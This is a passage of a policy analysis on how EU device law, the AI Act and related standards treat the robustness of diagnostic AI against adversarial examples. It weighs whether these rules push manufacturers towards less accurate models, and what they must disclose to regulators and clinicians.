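The guidance suggests testing methods such as scanning for known vulnerabilities, feeding the software malformed data, and hiring people to try to break in. These tests can reveal an open port or a program that crashes on a damaged file. They don't measure robust accuracy, because an adversarial example is usually a valid image that the program processes normally. A manufacturer could therefore run all of these tests without learning whether a change of 4/255 per pixel reverses the diagnosis.

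If manipulation leads to a serious incident, such as a dangerous delay in treatment, the manufacturer must report it to the authorities, normally within 15 days and within 10 if the patient dies, but it can do this only if it discovers the manipulation.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act classes a medical AI product as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment under the MDR or IVDR. This covers nearly all the diagnostic software discussed so far. Article 15 requires these products to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The appropriate level depends on the product's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

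Consistent accuracy may matter as much as initial accuracy. In London, Google's mammography system flagged too many women because its thresholds were out of date. A manufacturer that only repeated its original accuracy figure would miss this kind of problem.

Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately, as the text on the European Commission's website shows:

| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
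|---|---|---|
| Cause of the problem | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities |
| Required resilience | "As resilient as possible" | Resilient, with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Measures it mentions | Redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks |
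| Examples in diagnosis | A blurred scan, a missing view, images from an unfamiliar scanner | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data |

In their 2025 article on robustness and cybersecurity in the AI Act, Nolte, Rateike and Finck connect paragraph 4 with what engineers call non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. A manufacturer therefore can't use a model's good performance on blurred or compressed images to satisfy paragraph 5, or its good performance under attack to satisfy paragraph 4. Mouton's adversarially trained network for chest X-rays, for example, resisted attacks but did no better on degraded images.

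The AI Act's wording on accidents is stronger than its wording on attacks. "As resilient as possible" resembles the MDR's requirement to reduce risks as far as possible, while measures against attacks only have to suit the circumstances, which gives manufacturers room to choose. Article 15(5) mentions adversarial examples but doesn't require adversarial training, and it lists detection alongside prevention. A device that accepts only signed images and refers suspicious ones to a doctor might therefore comply even if its model isn't robust.

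The duty in Article 15 applies to the whole AI system, which can include signature checks, a detector and a procedure for withholding doubtful results. An ordinary network for tissue slides with a robust accuracy near zero is plainly fragile, but a system with these safeguards may be less so. It is less clear how far a manufacturer may count the radiologist's reading towards compliance, because paragraph 4 refers to technical and organisational measures, whereas paragraph 5 refers to technical solutions. An independent human reading reduces the risk that the technical solutions have to address, but it probably can't replace them.

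The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly covers an intruder in a hospital archive. A dishonest clinic, however, may be authorised to submit images to an insurer's model but not to mislead it. The later sentence on adversarial examples covers inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" and doesn't limit who designs them. The wording doesn't settle the point, but I would read the paragraph as covering the clinic too, because the opposite reading would leave out the attackers who have the easiest access.

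Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics", but doesn't mention cybersecurity. If adversarial examples fall under cybersecurity, as paragraph 5 suggests, the Commission could meet this requirement without encouraging any test for them, though it could include one under "other relevant performance metrics".

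### Balancing the requirements

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system, and Article 9(4) deals most directly with the conflict between accuracy and robustness. When choosing safeguards, the manufacturer must consider how the Act's requirements affect one another and seek "an appropriate balance" in fulfilling them. It must therefore consider both accuracy and robustness when choosing a defence.

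Article 9 also requires manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". Read together with the paragraph on balance, this duty is better understood as requiring the lowest overall risk than as requiring every available defence, because manufacturers also have to reduce the risk that a defence causes a missed cancer. Read alone, the duty could seem stricter than the MDR, since adversarial training is feasible for almost any neural network.

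Annex I of the MDR compares a device's benefits with its risks and states that a measure which worsens the ratio isn't required, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act refers to an acceptable remaining risk and an appropriate balance without giving a formula. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so a defence that leaves average accuracy almost unchanged but particularly harms women with dense breast tissue, for example, could raise questions of both discrimination and clinical benefit.

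The manufacturer must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it has defined beforehand. It should not pick the best of several trained models and then set a threshold which that model already meets. A useful threshold for adversarial robustness would state the attack, the perturbation budget and the lowest acceptable accuracy under that attack. Article 9 leaves those choices to the manufacturer and covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce. The manufacturer has only partial control over the security of a hospital's archive, for example.

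### How the two regimes combine

MDCG 2025-6, which the MDCG published jointly with the European Artificial Intelligence Board in June 2025, explains how the AI Act and device law apply to the same product, each filling gaps in the other. A device's class under the MDR determines whether a notified body is involved, and therefore whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The AI Act doesn't raise the device's MDR class.

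Manufacturers can use one quality management system and one set of technical documents for both the MDR and the AI Act, and they can include the AI Act's risk analysis in the one the MDR already requires. A single analysis of manipulated mammograms could then support compliance with Annex I of the MDR and Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act.

A single assessment is also meant to cover both device law and the AI Act. Under the official text of the amended Article 43, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the manufacturer follows the procedure in device law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. Other amendments let notified bodies apply once for authorisation under both laws, where device law provides for this.

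Under the AI Act, notified bodies may demand further tests, or carry out their own if the manufacturer's are inadequate. If all other reasonable means fail, they can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. The strongest attacks need that access, so a notified body that obtains it could check for itself whether a reported robust accuracy is too high. It would need staff who know how to design an adaptive attack.

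The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component", the term that brings some AI parts of larger products under the high-risk rules. AI that only provides convenience or improves efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This should make little difference to software like Vara's, which is itself the medical device. It might matter more for a scanner's built-in program that only speeds up the workflow.

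A tool that helps an insurer decide on payments may fall outside these requirements, because it isn't a medical device if it has no medical purpose. The AI Act also lists some insurance and public benefit systems as high-risk, including those that price an individual's health insurance or decide who is eligible for public healthcare. A private insurer's program for checking claims doesn't clearly belong in either category. Such tools have the strongest case for robust accuracy because they are the most likely to be manipulated, but their legal duty to provide it may be the weakest.

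### The Cyber Resilience Act and hospital security

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for most products that contain software or connect to a network. It excludes products that fall under the MDR or IVDR, so a diagnostic device doesn't have to meet these requirements even if it connects to a network.

Since July 2026, the AI Act has had a shortcut for AI products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. If they meet certain conditions of that law, the authorities must treat them as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices, so their manufacturers will have to demonstrate resistance to attacks in another way.

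The Cyber Resilience Act can still help protect images on their way to the model. It covers ordinary network equipment, and probably archive software that only stores and transmits scans, because such software usually isn't a medical device. Most of its duties start in December 2027. The NIS 2 Directive, through national law, already requires larger healthcare providers to manage risks to their networks, including by controlling access and, where appropriate, using encryption. The exposed image servers that Yaben and colleagues found in January 2026 suggest that many organisations are far from meeting such expectations.

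### Standards

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that gives a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites it, meaning that a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement unless somebody shows otherwise. Such standards are voluntary, but in practice they often determine what a vague word like "appropriate" means.

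Under the MDR, the main standard for weighing benefits and risks is EN ISO 14971, on risk management. It describes how to identify hazards, estimate their likelihood and severity, and check whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each manufacturer sets its own acceptability criteria, so the standard contains no figure for robust accuracy.

In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act on ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They had finished none by the original deadline of April 2025. The most relevant drafts here are prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is finished and cited in the Official Journal.

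According to the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, late standards and late national arrangements for supervision and assessment made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation also directs the Commission to request, without undue delay, further standards that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and its sector's product law at the same time. A joint standard for medical devices could state how to test a diagnostic model under attack and how to weigh the result against its clean accuracy.

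Such a standard is more desirable because the drafts cover cybersecurity and accuracy separately. Under Article 15, adversarial examples fall under cybersecurity and diagnostic performance falls under accuracy. If one document requires more resistance to attacks and another requires fewer diagnostic errors, a manufacturer could follow both and still have no guidance on which of two models to choose. If suitable standards don't appear, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity.

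### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules until standards and guidance were ready, but to keep applying the Act directly to medical devices. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that members of the European Parliament favoured less stringent AI Act duties for products that sector laws already regulate, including medical devices. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, Parliament supported moving the AI requirements into those laws entirely, while the Council, which represents the national governments, wanted both sets of rules to apply.

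The result is a compromise closer to the Council's position. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, kept medical devices under the high-risk rules but delayed when those rules apply. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a law firm's briefing, gives the new date for most AI-enabled devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than the original. The rules will cover a product already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly.

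A new paragraph of Article 2 still addresses Parliament's concern about duplication. It allows the Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. These limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission must specify which products and duties they cover, and on what conditions, by 2 August 2027.

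Equivalence should be fairly easy to show for accuracy, because Annex I already requires sufficient diagnostic performance and the MDR requires clinical evidence for it. It is harder to show for resistance to manipulation, because the MDR covers information security and unauthorised access in general terms but doesn't mention adversarial examples or poisoned training data. The Commission could argue that the duty to manage all foreseeable risks includes them. But unless it also required suitable tests, a general duty would replace a specific one, and it would be hard to argue that the level of protection was the same.

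| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Duties on accuracy, security and benefit-risk balance under the MDR and IVDR |
| Early 2027 | Parliament aims to vote on the reform of device law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can limit AI Act duties |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules of the AI Act start to apply to medical devices |

### The pending reform of device law

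A separate reform could make much of this timetable irrelevant. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) is meant to simplify the MDR and IVDR, and would move both from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under the laws in Section A.

Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in Section B, and Articles 9 and 15 are not among them. Diagnostic software would still count as high-risk, but its manufacturer would no longer have a direct duty under the AI Act to guard against adversarial examples or to balance the Act's requirements. The Commission could later add AI requirements to device law under powers the proposal would give it.

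The Council of the EU's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, records that several national delegations supported a single framework for AI-enabled devices. Some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. Governments had not yet decided how far device law should adopt requirements from the Cyber Resilience Act. Adopting them could close part of the gap left by that Act's exclusion of medical devices.

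Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, said the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its criticism suggests that the committee kept, at least in substance, the proposal to move medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk rules.

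Five days later, the health ministers agreed on the Council's negotiating position, as Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) reports. Luxembourg's health ministry, quoted in Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026), said that the compromise would simplify the rules while maintaining a high level of public health protection. The TÜV-Verband welcomed some progress but again warned of weaker safety requirements for AI. It proposed fewer checks and lower costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of fewer checks for everybody.

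Industry takes the opposite view on the AI Act. MedTech Europe (2026) has long argued for placing the AI requirements in the MDR and IVDR, so that manufacturers don't face overlapping duties. In May 2026, it also supported the direction of the wider reform, including certificates without an expiry date and simpler procedures for changing a device. Simpler procedures could improve security if they let manufacturers fix a vulnerable model sooner, but they could also let a less sensitive model reach patients with less scrutiny.

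Both associations have a financial interest, since manufacturers pay for the assessments and some of the TÜV-Verband's members carry them out. The argument against duplication is reasonable where the two laws require the same thing, as they largely do for diagnostic accuracy. It is weaker for manipulation, because only the AI Act contains an explicit duty concerning adversarial examples. Moving that duty into device law would preserve it, but if legislators removed it first and left its replacement to later Commission rules, manufacturers would have only the MDR's general requirements to follow until those rules applied.

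The reform would also make notified bodies' involvement more proportionate to each device's risk. Any diagnostic software that no longer needed their assessment would stop being high-risk under the AI Act, whichever section of the annex listed the MDR.

The full Parliament still has to vote and then negotiate a final text with the Council. Unless the new law takes effect before 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk rules will start to apply to medical devices on that date, with whatever limits the Commission has set by then.

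## Whether the rules push manufacturers towards lower accuracy

EU law sets no minimum robust accuracy, but it could still make diagnostic devices less accurate if a robust model is the easiest way through an assessment. That worry rests on four premises:

1. EU law requires diagnostic AI to resist adversarial examples.
2. A manufacturer can show this resistance only by changing the model.
3. Changing the model makes it less accurate on ordinary patients.
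4. Manufacturers will accept that loss rather than argue that a lower level of robustness is appropriate.

The claim that making a model robust to adversarial attacks lowers its accuracy is mostly true at the perturbation budgets researchers usually test. The claim that manufacturers can comply only by changing the model is false for most devices, at least as the law is worded. Manufacturers' behaviour is the hardest part to judge because it depends on standards that are still unfinished.

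### What the duty leaves open

Manufacturers will have to deal with adversarial examples if the AI Act stays as it is. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the political agreement of May 2026 exempted industrial AI after pressure from Germany but did not exempt medical devices.

Article 15 of the AI Act only requires security solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. A manufacturer has to address manipulation, but may conclude that its device needs little additional protection. The premise that the law requires protection against manipulation is therefore true only in a weak sense.

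The pending reform of device law could further weaken the argument that the rules push manufacturers towards lower accuracy. The German manufacturers' association ZVEI, writing in E-HEALTH-COM (2026), fully supports the plan to stop applying Article 15 of the AI Act directly to medical devices. If legislators adopt the plan, the argument would have to rest on the MDR's general security requirements.

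### Whether only a changed model will do

Article 15 lists detection and response alongside prevention, so a manufacturer can rely on defences around the model. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows the same structure in its chapter on adversarial attacks, which has separate parts on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling them. A "control" is a measure that limits the consequences of an attack, and the draft defines it to include both technical and organisational measures. This helps a manufacturer who wants credit for a radiologist's independent reading, which is an organisational measure.

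The draft standard is less helpful with signatures and encryption, which protect images without affecting the model's accuracy. It covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity, which probably includes signature checks, to other standards. A manufacturer could still use a signature check to argue that the risk of altered images is small, because the draft requires an analysis of the circumstances in which the device operates. But a manufacturer following the draft's list of measures would look at the model first.

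Test results also depend on what the tester attacks. The draft's section on adversarial testing includes assumptions about what the attacker knows. If the tester feeds altered images straight into an ordinary network for tissue slides, robust accuracy will be close to zero, however well the hospital protects its archive. If the tester has to get the images past the signature check first, the same product may do very well. Both tests are legitimate, but only the first creates pressure to retrain the model.

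Defences around the model may not be enough for a tool that judges images submitted by someone with a stake in the result, and the premise is closer to true in that case. Where it is true, whoever chooses the budget ε has a large influence on how much diagnostic accuracy the device loses.

### Specification overfitting

A test can also make a device worse if developers optimise for passing it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a requirement, such as robustness, from a specification, which a tester can measure. For example, "the device should be hard to fool" is a requirement, and "balanced accuracy of at least 50% under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255" is a specification. *Specification overfitting* occurs when developers improve the measured figure but make the system worse at its main task or at meeting the underlying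 requirement.

If that specification were the pass mark, Mouton's ordinary network for tissue slides would fail and the adversarially trained one would pass. A manufacturer with both networks could sell only the adversarially trained one, which makes about twice as many errors on ordinary patients.

Other pass marks have different weaknesses:

| Pass mark | How a worse device could meet it |
|---|---|
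| A minimum share of correct answers under attack | A program that never flags anybody would score 99.4% on the Swiss screening data and find no cancer |
| A maximum drop in accuracy under attack | A model can reduce the drop by being less accurate on clean images |
| A minimum balanced accuracy under one kind of attack | A model can learn to resist that attack and remain vulnerable to others |

A limit on the maximum drop in accuracy under attack can reward lower clean accuracy, even though it may look like the fairest of these measures. In Zhang's TRADES networks for small photographs, raising β from 2 to 5 reduced the drop from 37.0 to 31.1 points. Of that 5.9-point reduction, 3.5 points came from lower clean accuracy and only 2.4 from better accuracy under attack. This type of measure has some official standing. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025),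 a technical report that the European standards bodies have adopted describes one family of methods that define robustness as a limited fall in performance.

Robustness to one attack is a poor guide to robustness to others. *Auto-ART* reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when testers attacked leading photograph models in several ways. It also cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. A manufacturer could give up clean accuracy to pass a test with one kind of attack and still have a device that another kind easily fools.

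Manufacturers get little guidance from research on how to avoid this. Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 papers on language, vision and other AI systems that measured an additional property, such as fairness or robustness. Researchers also tried to improve the property in 62 papers, and 48 examined how this affected other measures. But 59 gave no recommendation on how developers should use the additional measure, and only one gave concrete advice on using it to build a better system overall. The review didn't focus on medical devices and covers papers only up to mid-2023.

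Roth and colleagues also think the AI Act assumes, without saying so, that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that adapting a system to meet a specification won't harm its overall performance. The first criticism is fair, given how many properties people call robustness. The second goes too far. Article 9 of the Act requires an appropriate balance between the requirements, and Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover decisions about possible trade-offs between them. Legislators evidently expected conflicts but didn't say how to resolve them, and a manufacturer that meets a harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity even if the adaptation made other parts of its product worse.

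A standard on attacks would not create a presumption that the device is accurate enough, or that its benefits outweigh its risks under the MDR, so the manufacturer would still have to show both. But because the MDR requires only "sufficient" accuracy, the most accurate devices can lose the most accuracy and still meet the requirement.

### Standards and assessors

Following a harmonised standard is easier than arguing for an exception, because a manufacturer that departs from the standard loses the presumption of conformity and must itself show that its device complies. A small company with one product and little money may retrain its model to meet the standard just to avoid a dispute that would delay its certificate.

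The draft cybersecurity standard could support either a strict or a flexible approach. Its introduction calls for an appropriate level of security and proportionate measures, and states that nobody can eliminate every risk. According to its scope, however, it will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, and one section covers acceptance criteria for tests. If the final version lets manufacturers set those criteria according to the risks of their device, the pressure to lower accuracy will be modest. If it fixes an attack budget and a pass mark for all high-risk AI, it could push manufacturers towards lower accuracy, as critics fear.

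The draft also lets manufacturers use alternative measures if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided they justify this in the technical documentation. That exception is a poor fit for adversarial training, because almost any manufacturer with a neural network could use the technique, and the objection to it is that it may harm patients. It would help if the final standard explicitly allowed manufacturers to reject a technique for clinical reasons.

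The split between standards may also get worse. The existing draft covers accuracy and robustness together, but work on a separate robustness standard began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. DIN gives the same start date for a separate accuracy standard. Cybersecurity is covered in another document, so three groups of requirements could affect the same decision about one model. The risk management standard would be a natural place to reconcile them, but Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as still in development.

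Assessors may add to the pressure even without a pass mark. In 2024, the notified bodies' associations IG-NB and Team-NB published a common questionnaire for assessors on AI in medical devices. The effect of such a questionnaire depends on its wording. For example, a manufacturer asked whether it has analysed the risk of manipulated inputs could answer with signatures, a detector or a reasoned decision to do nothing more. Asking for the model's accuracy under attack would encourage assessors to compare the figure with that of the last product they saw.

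Robust accuracy is also easier to check than safeguards that depend on how hospitals use the device. An assessor can quickly compare a robust accuracy of 57% with a threshold. Whether hospitals will reject unsigned images, or whether radiologists will read images before seeing the software's answer, depends on people who aren't present at the assessment. Software already makes robust accuracy easy to measure. *Auto-ART*, for example, runs more than 50 attacks and maps the results to the AI Act's requirements. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting compliance report could give robust accuracy more weight than the risk justifies.

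### Liability for attacks and for missed disease

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

Several of its rules increase the risk for a manufacturer that neglects attacks:

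- Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective.
- They must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

Once Article 15 applies, a patient would have a promising legal case if an attacker hid their cancer from the model and the manufacturer had done nothing about adversarial examples. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer a model with reasonably high robust accuracy.

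The same directive protects the patient whose cancer the robust model misses on an untouched scan. A manufacturer can avoid liability if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, but no EU rule sets a required level of robust accuracy, so it would be hard to argue that the law required the less accurate model. Following a voluntary standard would be useful evidence but would not automatically provide this defence. Roth and colleagues expected compliance with standards to make claims very difficult, but they were writing about the Commission's 2022 proposals. One of those, a separate directive on AI liability that the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to prove causation against manufacturers that broke the rules.

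Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If its files contained a comparison in which the ordinary model found three more cancers in every hundred than the model it sold, the choice would be awkward to explain unless the files also contained a good reason for it. A claimant would still have to link the loss of accuracy to their own missed diagnosis, which is difficult because every model misses some cancers.

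It is unclear whether manufacturers should worry more about claims over missed disease or claims over manipulated scans. Missed disease is far more common than any known manipulation of scans, and a good forgery may never be detected. But a court may accept that a device with a stated sensitivity of 87% misses some cancers, and be less forgiving about a security weakness that researchers have described since 2018. Liability gives manufacturers a reason to take attacks seriously and document their decisions, but it is weak evidence that they will sacrifice accuracy.

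### Pressure to keep devices accurate

Hospitals notice some losses of clean accuracy quickly. If a mammography program recalls too many healthy women, radiologists see the extra work within weeks. The London services would have seen it if they had been using Google's system routinely with its old thresholds. Robust accuracy can't be observed in ordinary work, and a purchaser comparing two products will find figures for sensitivity and specificity but probably none for resistance to attacks.

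This gives an advantage to competitors that keep the more accurate model and protect it in other ways. A manufacturer with good trial results also has a reason to leave its model unchanged, because repeating a large screening trial takes years. Studies on stored scans would be cheaper, but they might reveal a loss of accuracy that the company would have to explain to its customers.

The AI Act's transitional rule has a similar effect, because retraining an existing device to resist attacks could count as a significant design change. A manufacturer might then postpone a worthwhile improvement in robustness because it would bring the whole product under the high-risk rules.

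The MDR's benefit-risk rule adds a legal argument to these commercial motives. In *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, Chakraborty and Setty (2026) describe the MDR as the more specific law and the AI Act as the more general one, and think the two can work together without conflict. If they are right, the benefit-risk rule should guide what counts as an appropriate level of robustness.

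For adversarial attacks, the usual preference for the more specific rule doesn't settle whether the MDR or the AI Act should prevail, because the MDR is more specific about medical benefit and the AI Act is more specific about adversarial examples. The safest reading is that manufacturers must satisfy both, using the flexibility in the word "appropriate" to avoid harming patients.

### What manufacturers have done so far

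None of the works cited here documents a manufacturer accepting lower diagnostic accuracy to satisfy EU rules on robustness. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the AI Act's robustness duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices, and companies rarely publish the models they chose not to sell or their correspondence with notified bodies.

The public complaints of ZVEI and MedTech Europe are about double regulation. They may be justified, but they don't show that any company has made a model less accurate.

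Commercial pressure makes weak testing more likely than a widespread loss of accuracy. If the rules require a robustness test but leave its details to the manufacturer, a company can test only tiny perturbations or use a weak attack, report a high robust accuracy and keep its model as it is. Published research shows how easily this can happen by accident. Tamponi and colleagues warn of "superficial compliance" if standards remain too general. Patients with unaltered scans would lose nothing, but hospitals would believe they had protection they lacked.

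The claim that the rules push manufacturers towards lower accuracy is most plausible for a small company whose device works without a doctor, if the final standard sets a fixed pass mark and the assessor gives little credit for other defences. It is much less plausible for an established mammography product that radiologists use as a second opinion.

### Proposals for setting the required level

Legal scholars and engineers disagree about how much of this decision the law should make. Carovano and Meinke (2021), in *Improving Fairness and Cybersecurity in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, argue that conflicts between accuracy, fairness and cybersecurity are often unavoidable and that the draft Act failed to deal with them. They expect developers to protect their systems mainly against the threats that interfere least with profit, which is almost the reverse of the worry about lost accuracy.

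They propose a duty to sell only models on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on another. The self-training results for photographs by Raghunathan and colleagues show what this would do:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% | Yes |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% | Yes |
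| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% | Yes |
| TRADES without extra images | 84.0% | 55.4% | No |

Under this duty, a manufacturer able to use robust self-training could not sell the model in the last row, because robust self-training is better on both measures. This would prevent a company from blaming robustness for a loss of accuracy that better training could avoid. But the duty doesn't determine which of the other three models a manufacturer should choose, and even the one with almost no robustness would be legal.

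Carovano and Meinke propose a "reasonability principle" for choosing a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Developers would have to avoid extreme trade-offs and explain why they rejected other models on the frontier. Article 9 of the final Act comes fairly close to this by requiring an appropriate balance. Carovano and Meinke also want a public body to be able to set binding thresholds for particular uses, with the European Parliament's approval, because standards organisations lack democratic accountability.

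Their demonstration used a program that scores photographs of job applicants. Medicine would be more complicated because sensitivity and specificity matter separately, as do the attack budget and the type of attack. With that many measures, hardly any model is worse than another on all of them, so the duty would exclude very few. A binding threshold would exclude more, but it could also encourage specification overfitting, whoever approved it.

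Tamponi and colleagues want standards that depend on the context. They ask which aspect of performance must remain stable, and which changes to the input the system must withstand. They compare two medical studies that used neural networks to detect disease in images. The kidney cancer study by Ghaffari Laleh's team tested resistance to deliberate attacks. The other study trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it worked on a different population. The studies examined different kinds of robustness, so a single test would not have suited both.

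One proposal is to have general standards for shared principles and terms, and more detailed standards for each field. A regularly updated collection of tests and good practice would help manufacturers choose methods as attacks change. This wouldn't require a new law, because the Commission's request for AI standards already allows specifications for particular uses. But the standards organisations, which missed their first deadline by a wide margin, would have to write more standards.

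Other critics think more detailed rules would add to the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly delayed its requirements. Removing duties would reduce the pressure to retrain models, but also the pressure to sign images or test for attacks, measures that reduce accuracy little or not at all.

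The best argument for keeping the law flexible is that the right level of robustness varies widely between devices. A program that supports a radiologist and one that approves insurance payments could use the same neural network but face entirely different attackers. The draft cybersecurity standard also notes that defences are still changing and are more mature for some types of system than for others. A required level of robustness fixed in 2027 could soon be too easy for some devices to meet and harmful for others.

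A flexible pass mark is easier to defend than a flexible test. A standard for mammography software could specify the attacks, the image size and how to measure ε, so that manufacturers could not get a good result by choosing a weak test. It could leave the acceptable result to the benefit-risk assessment and let manufacturers count defences outside the model. It should also set the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity and specificity on unaltered images. Notified bodies would then have to judge whether the manufacturer's reasons for accepting the result are convincing, which takes more expertise than comparing a score with a threshold.

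## What to disclose to regulators and to clinicians

A notified body can judge a manufacturer's choice between two models only if the manufacturer records what it compared and why it chose the one it did. Clinicians need far less detail, but they need to know how often the software is wrong and when to distrust it. EU law requires documents for both audiences, but only the file for regulators has to explain trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

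### The file for regulators

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page reproduces the AI Act's list of what this file must contain. The manufacturer must describe its main design choices and the reasons for them, including any trade-offs it made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the choice between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network belongs in the file.

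The file must also contain the metrics used for accuracy and robustness, an explanation of why they suit the system, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for. For cybersecurity, the annex requires only a description of the "measures put in place", so a manufacturer could list password protections and encryption methods without reporting accuracy under attack.

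The annex also doesn't explicitly require test results for models the manufacturer rejected. A manufacturer could write that it rejected adversarial training for clinical reasons and leave out the test results. The notified body would then have to ask for them.

The MDR's technical documentation must include the benefit-risk analysis, the risk management results and the software tests. The clinical evaluation, which assembles the evidence that the device works in patients, must consider unfavourable as well as favourable data. If a manufacturer sells the robust version and a study on stored scans showed that it finds fewer cancers, that study belongs in the evaluation.

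One report could serve both the AI Act and device law. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) recommends linking the Article 15 tests to the clinical requirements of device law, and measuring performance for the intended purpose instead of on generic benchmarks. By that standard, robust accuracy measured on 32-by-32-pixel images would be weak evidence in the file of a mammography program.

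If the pending reform moves medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk rules, Annex IV will no longer apply to them directly. The explicit duty to record trade-offs will then disappear unless the Commission restores it under device law.

### The instructions for use

Article 15(3) of the AI Act requires manufacturers to state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must also give the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change these levels. Where appropriate, they must include results for particular groups of patients and specifications for the input data.

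A manufacturer that has measured robust accuracy would find it hard to justify leaving the figure out. But Article 13 doesn't define a "level" of cybersecurity, so another manufacturer might name the standard it followed and give no figure. The article also doesn't require anyone to tell hospitals about a more accurate version, so a hospital that reads "sensitivity 87%" can't know that the same company had a model with 90%.

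Under the MDR, the instructions for use must cover the device's performance, its remaining risks and any warnings. For software, they must also describe the IT security measures the hospital needs, including protection against unauthorised access. A manufacturer that keeps an ordinary model and relies on signed images must therefore tell hospitals in the instructions to leave the signature check switched on, because its risk analysis holds only if they do.

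| Document | Who sees it | Must it explain the trade-off? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical file | Notified body and authorities | Yes |
| MDR technical documentation and clinical evaluation | Notified body and authorities | Only as part of the benefit-risk analysis |
| Instructions for use | Hospitals and clinicians | No explicit duty |
| Public performance summary | Everybody, for some devices | No explicit duty |

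### Which devices need a public summary

The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, and the IVDR requires a similar one for class C and D devices. Software that looks for cancer on tissue slides is in class C, so the public should get a summary. A mammography program in class IIa or IIb doesn't need one, although both may use the same kind of network and look for the same disease. A manufacturer that successfully argues for a lower class under the MDR can therefore avoid publishing a summary.

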